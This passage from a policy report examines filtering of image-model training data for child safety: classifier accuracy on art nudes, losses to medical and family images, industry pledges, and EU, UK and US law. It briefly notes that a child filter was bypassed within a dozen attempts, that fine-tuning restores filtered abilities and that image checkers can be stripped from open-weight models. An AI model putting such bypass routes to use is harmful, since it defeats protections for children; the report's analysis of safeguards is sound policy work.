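Removing adult sexual content leaves family scenes in the data, but it can also remove pictures of other subjects. For example, DALL-E 2's filters targeted sexual and violent pictures but also removed pictures of women.

A filtered model will probably also draw human anatomy less well, because it has been trained on fewer pictures of people. The strict adult-content filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed many harmless pictures of people, and Stability AI reported that the model was much better at buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. After loosening the filter and training the model further, the company reported better anatomy and hands. The extra training may explain some of that improvement, and the claims come from the company's own product announcement.

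The evidence on art is more precise, although it comes from research on social media moderation. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three adult-content classifiers on 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored. They also measured how many of 3,043 pornographic pictures each classifier caught.

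| Classifier | WikiArt nudes flagged | Censored contemporary works flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.0% | 34.7% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.8% | 47.9% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.4% | 21.5% | 72.2% |

How much art a filter removes depends heavily on the classifier. NudeNet would have left 92% of the WikiArt nudes in a training set while removing nearly all the pornography. OpenNSFW2 caught no more pornography but would have removed more than a third of the nudes, including about half of the female nudes from before 1800. Private Detector flagged the least art, mainly because it flagged less nudity in general.

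All three did worse on the contemporary works, but these are an unusually hard test because every one had already been censored somewhere. Riccio and colleagues also found that a method using both text and image was better at recognising artistic nudity. That method should suit training data, where every picture comes with a caption, and a title or an artist's name may be enough to keep a painting in the dataset.

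For medicine, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes how AI-made anatomical illustrations are used in teaching, patient education and public health, and many of these must show an unclothed body accurately. Adult-content classifiers can mistake innocent nudity for adult content. Two of the three that Leu and colleagues audited flagged children up to 14 more often than any other age group, and many of the flagged children were babies who were undressed or in nappies. A developer who chose an adult-content filter to keep children in the data could therefore still lose pictures needed for a guide to infant care.

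Rules applied after training can also block medical pictures. When Wiegand and colleagues requested images of patients with HIV or liver cirrhosis, Adobe's service blocked them because of company guidelines. A provider can lift such a rule for a hospital in a day, but a model that never learned a subject needs more training to draw it.

On this evidence, for most general tools, an adult-content filter limits what the model can draw less than a child filter does, provided that the developer picks the classifier carefully and checks what happens to pictures of women. The losses in art and anatomy partly come from classifier errors, which a better classifier can reduce. Child filtering removes family scenes even when the classifier works correctly, because those scenes contain children. Either filter can remove breastfeeding pictures, since they show a baby and often a bare breast, so a maternity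 clinic that wants such pictures should test whether the model can draw them, whichever filter the developer used.

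## What laws, standards and company pledges ask for

No binding rule in the EU or Britain requires developers to remove pictures of children from training data. The strictest rule is an EU ban on AI systems that can generate CSAM and lack adequate safeguards. It has applied since 2 December 2026 and lets providers choose their own safeguards. Some companies have promised to do more about their training data, but these promises are voluntary, and outsiders can rarely check whether companies have kept them.

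### The 2024 pledges

In April 2024, ten companies signed up to the Safety by Design principles, an initiative led by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Thorn (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI and a large site for sharing models. Another AI company, Invoke, joined in July.

The companies all agreed to find and remove CSAM from their training data, along with other material that sexually exploits children, and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities. They also agreed to "address the risk" of training on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. That wording is looser than the separation rule in Thorn's guidelines. A company could train on both kinds of material, block suspicious prompts, and argue that it had addressed the risk.

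Two of the signatories published their own versions of the commitments. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* repeats the shared wording and adds a specific promise to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training data for its image, video and audio models. OpenAI's list (2024) includes promises to detect, remove and report abuse material but doesn't mention the combination of children and adult content.

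OpenAI adopted the principles as a whole, so the shared commitment still applies to it despite the omission. But training a model on both kinds of picture would not breach the company's own list.

The signatories promised to stress-test their models for the ability to produce CSAM, as far as the law allows, and to publish their progress. They did not promise to measure how many pictures their data filters miss, and the principles set no minimum detection rate. Thorn's detailed guidelines recommend different measures depending on whether a company releases its models openly. The published commitments don't cover what filtering might do to ordinary pictures of children.

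### Guidance and unfinished standards

In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 100-4, a report on reducing the risks of AI-generated content, including CSAM. The report is an overview of technical approaches, and no company has to follow it, although Thorn, which advised on it, calls it a standard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is also voluntary. Thorn contributed to it and counts two additions as successes. Companies that follow the code must class CSAM among the systemic risks of their models, and their documentation must explain what they do to keep it out of the training data. Going by Thorn's description, a company has to describe its filter but doesn't have to show how much CSAM it catches. The documentation requirement also doesn't cover ordinary pictures of children.

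Creţu and colleagues cite both documents when describing the growing interest in filtering training data, but point out that policymakers and researchers don't agree on what "filtering" means. Some use it for removing the unwanted material itself, others for removing one of its ingredients. A company can therefore truthfully claim to filter its data whether it has only compared its files with a list of known hashes or has removed every image of a child it could find.

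IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, is developing a more detailed standard. It approved the project, P3462, in March 2024 to turn Safety by Design into a recommended practice. The standard will cover the development, release and maintenance of closed models, open models and those in between. According to Thorn, the working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot.

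IEEE had not approved the standard, P3462, a year later. It is not among the new standards that IEEE's board approved in February, March, May and June 2026, or on the list that runs to 17 September. Even if IEEE publishes it soon, P3462 will be a recommended practice, which is not binding unless a law or contract refers to it.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (April 2026) sets out three priorities for US policy: updating laws to cover AI-generated and altered CSAM, improving companies' reports to investigators, and building safeguards into AI systems. The announcement doesn't mention training data. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, who gave feedback on the blueprint, welcomed its call for several layers of defence. They added that a voluntary framework is only as strong as its specific commitments and the industry's willingness to be held to them. *Statement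 on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), from the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, accused the company of offering "half-measures" to quiet public anger.

### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make CSAM. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December, the date given by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

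A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to make CSAM. A provider also may not market an ordinary system if both of these are true:

- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get CSAM from it without "significant technical modification".
- It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A user who asks for adults and accidentally gets a picture of someone who looks younger doesn't break it.

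Under the regulation, a system's training is one of the things that can make CSAM a foreseeable result, so a dataset that mixes children with adult sexual pictures could count against a provider. But the provider doesn't have to filter the dataset. The regulation's recitals, or introductory notes, give eight kinds of safeguard as examples. "Data cleaning" is the first, and the others include refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, restrictions on use, and abuse detection.

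The same recital comes closer than any of the pledges to requiring evidence. It counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generating the material. A child filter on its own would probably fail that test, because a dozen attempts were enough to get past one in the glasses experiment. A provider would also need other safeguards, and would have to test them lawfully, using whatever defence national law gives testers.

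### What the ban means for open-weight models

The European Union applies the same ban to open and closed releases but adjusts some duties. A provider that keeps control of its system, for example by offering it through a website, may be expected to track and report misuse. When someone gets around the safeguards, a provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The recital gives open-source release as an example.

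Of the eight kinds of safeguard, only data cleaning and refusal training change the weights. Most of the others work only while the provider or a cooperative user keeps them running. Deleting a built-in image checker from a downloaded model is a small change that a provider could hardly call a significant technical modification. The ban may therefore lead open-weight developers to filter their training data, even though the evidence for filtering is weakest for their models.

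Much will depend on whether fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which is a good argument that it does. The argument against is that it takes less than an hour and, as Creţu and colleagues note, websites have begun to offer it in one click. If fine-tuning is significant, an open-weight developer mainly has to show that the model as released resists misuse. If it isn't, no training filter so far would be enough, because all the filtered image models tested relearned what was missing when fine-tuned.

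The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans. It is unclear how the ban applies to someone who publishes only model weights, because it covers AI "systems", which the regulation treats as things built on models. But the mention of open-source releases suggests that legislators meant the ban to cover at least some of them.

Under the regulation's recitals, the ban on non-consensual intimate material still allows medical images and artistic nudes that don't realistically depict identifiable people. The recitals contain no similar assurance about ordinary pictures of children, perhaps because the ban doesn't prohibit them. A provider can still argue that filtering children out of training data would be an unreasonable safeguard for a picture-book tool, because safeguards only have to be reasonable for the specific system.

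*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but argues that EU legislators rushed the prohibitions and should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its list of bans. It also objects that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal to sell in the EU.

### British and American law

Britain has concentrated on tools made to create child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Its section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "for use for creating" such images. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison. The official text still marked the section as not yet in force on 25 August 2026, though this may have changed since.

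On its plain wording, the offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so it would cover a copy fine-tuned to produce CSAM. It would probably not cover a general illustration model that could be misused in the same way, although a developer who knew that customers mainly wanted it for abuse would be taking a serious risk. The offence applies equally to open and closed models. It doesn't require anyone to screen training data, but Britain's older laws against possessing abuse images give developers a strong reason to do so.

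American federal law is further from regulating models. The definition of child pornography in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8) covers visual depictions, and model weights are not visual depictions. A company that knowingly keeps CSAM in a training set risks prosecution for the images. 18 U.S.C. 2258A requires technology companies to report suspected exploitation they discover, but it has long specified that it doesn't require them to search for it. The reporting rule therefore favors a company that never checks its data, since that company has nothing to report. State laws vary, and a developer needs to check them separately.

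### The instruments compared

A dash means that the accounts published by Thorn, OpenAI and IEEE don't answer the question.

| Instrument and status | Remove CSAM only, or also separate children from adult content? | Different rules for open and closed models? | Evidence that the filter works? | Cost to legitimate pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design pledges, April 2024, voluntary | Both, though the second only loosely | Yes, in the detailed guidelines | Model tests and progress reports, but no measurement of the filter | Not mentioned |
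| NIST AI 100-4, 2024, voluntary | – | – | Not required | – |
| EU code of practice, 2025, voluntary | CSAM | – | A description of how the company removes CSAM | – |
| IEEE P3462, draft, not approved by 17 September 2026 | – | Covers both | – | – |
| OpenAI's blueprint, April 2026, policy proposals | – | – | – | – |
| EU ban, binding since 2 December 2026 | Requires neither; data cleaning is one option | Same ban, but some duties depend on the release | Yes, for the safeguards as a whole | Only indirectly, since safeguards must be reasonable |
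| UK section 72, passed in April 2026, not in force on 25 August | Requires neither | No | No | Only indirectly, by targeting tools made for abuse |
| US federal criminal law, in force | Bans CSAM itself; no separation rule | No | No | No |

### What companies disclose

Thorn published the first overall progress figures in October 2025. The signatories had blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, shown users millions of warning messages, and filtered "multiple" training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. They had also sent hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM to NCMEC. The companies supplied much of this information, and Thorn did not verify it.

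Thorn concludes that Safety by Design is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The figures show that companies acted, but not how well their actions worked. A company that blocked 200,000 attempts may have stopped nearly all attempts or only half. "Multiple" datasets could be most of the signatories' data or a small part of it. The number of reports is especially hard to interpret because the signatories include Amazon, whose bulk reports distorted NCMEC's totals.

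None of the figures gives a filter's detection rate, the number of images it missed or the share of harmless pictures it removed, which are what a person judging the filter most needs to know. OpenAI had published some of this for its 2021 and 2022 filters, before it signed the pledge. Most of the open-weight video developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined didn't mention data curation at all.

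Creţu made the same criticism in July 2026, telling Koltermann that many companies publicly support the child-safety recommendations without revealing which measures they have put in place or how effective these are. OpenAI and Stability AI have both promised yearly updates, which would be a natural place to publish the missing numbers.

Thorn's own review also found gaps, including that almost no open-source releases have durable markers showing that a picture came from AI. Thorn wants developers to apply the same safeguards to open-weight models as to closed ones, including data cleaning and documented tests for misuse, and to invest in research on defences that survive later tampering.

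### Should the law require filters?

The best argument for a legal duty is that voluntary filtering puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Stable Diffusion 2, for example, had to compete with its unfiltered predecessor. If every new model had to meet the same requirement, no developer could gain customers by skipping it. A law would also reach developers who never signed a pledge. Thorn wants shared rules for this reason, to make child safety "a requirement, not just a choice".

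The argument for requiring developers to check for known CSAM is convincing, because they can remove it with almost no effect on legitimate users. Such a duty would also end the odd incentive that American law gives them to avoid looking.

A duty to filter children out of training data is much harder to justify, because every model covered by the law would lose the ability to draw family scenes, including open-weight models that anyone can fine-tune. A law that required only "data filtering" would have a different problem. The term has no agreed definition, so a developer could comply with whichever version takes the least work.

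The burden would also be heavier for small developers. Creţu and colleagues point out that, without better software, only companies rich enough to have people check their pictures by hand could improve on current detection. If each picture took two seconds, checking two billion would take about 1.1 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 550 people. The largest AI companies could pay for that, but a university group or a small open-source project could not. Even automatic filtering could cost more than training a modest model.

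Small developers might respond to a filtering mandate by building on someone else's finished model, which would save them the expense of filtering but leave fewer organisations in control of the training data. Others might publish from a country without a mandate. Because open weights are easy to share across borders, a mandate in one region would affect its own developers more than the supply of models to offenders.

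The attorneys general who commented on OpenAI's blueprint object more generally that the threat keeps changing and "static solutions are insufficient". A law that prescribes one kind of filter could keep developers spending money on it after something better comes along. The EU avoids this by requiring a result, but that leaves small developers unsure what will satisfy a regulator.

Requiring developers to publish how well their filters work would cost far less than requiring a particular filter. A developer could have people label 10,000 pictures drawn at random from the filtered dataset. In the filtered version of CC3M, about 59 of those pictures would show a child, which is enough to estimate how many pictures of children remain in the whole dataset to within roughly 25%. The sample doesn't have to grow with the dataset, so a small developer could afford the same check as a large one.
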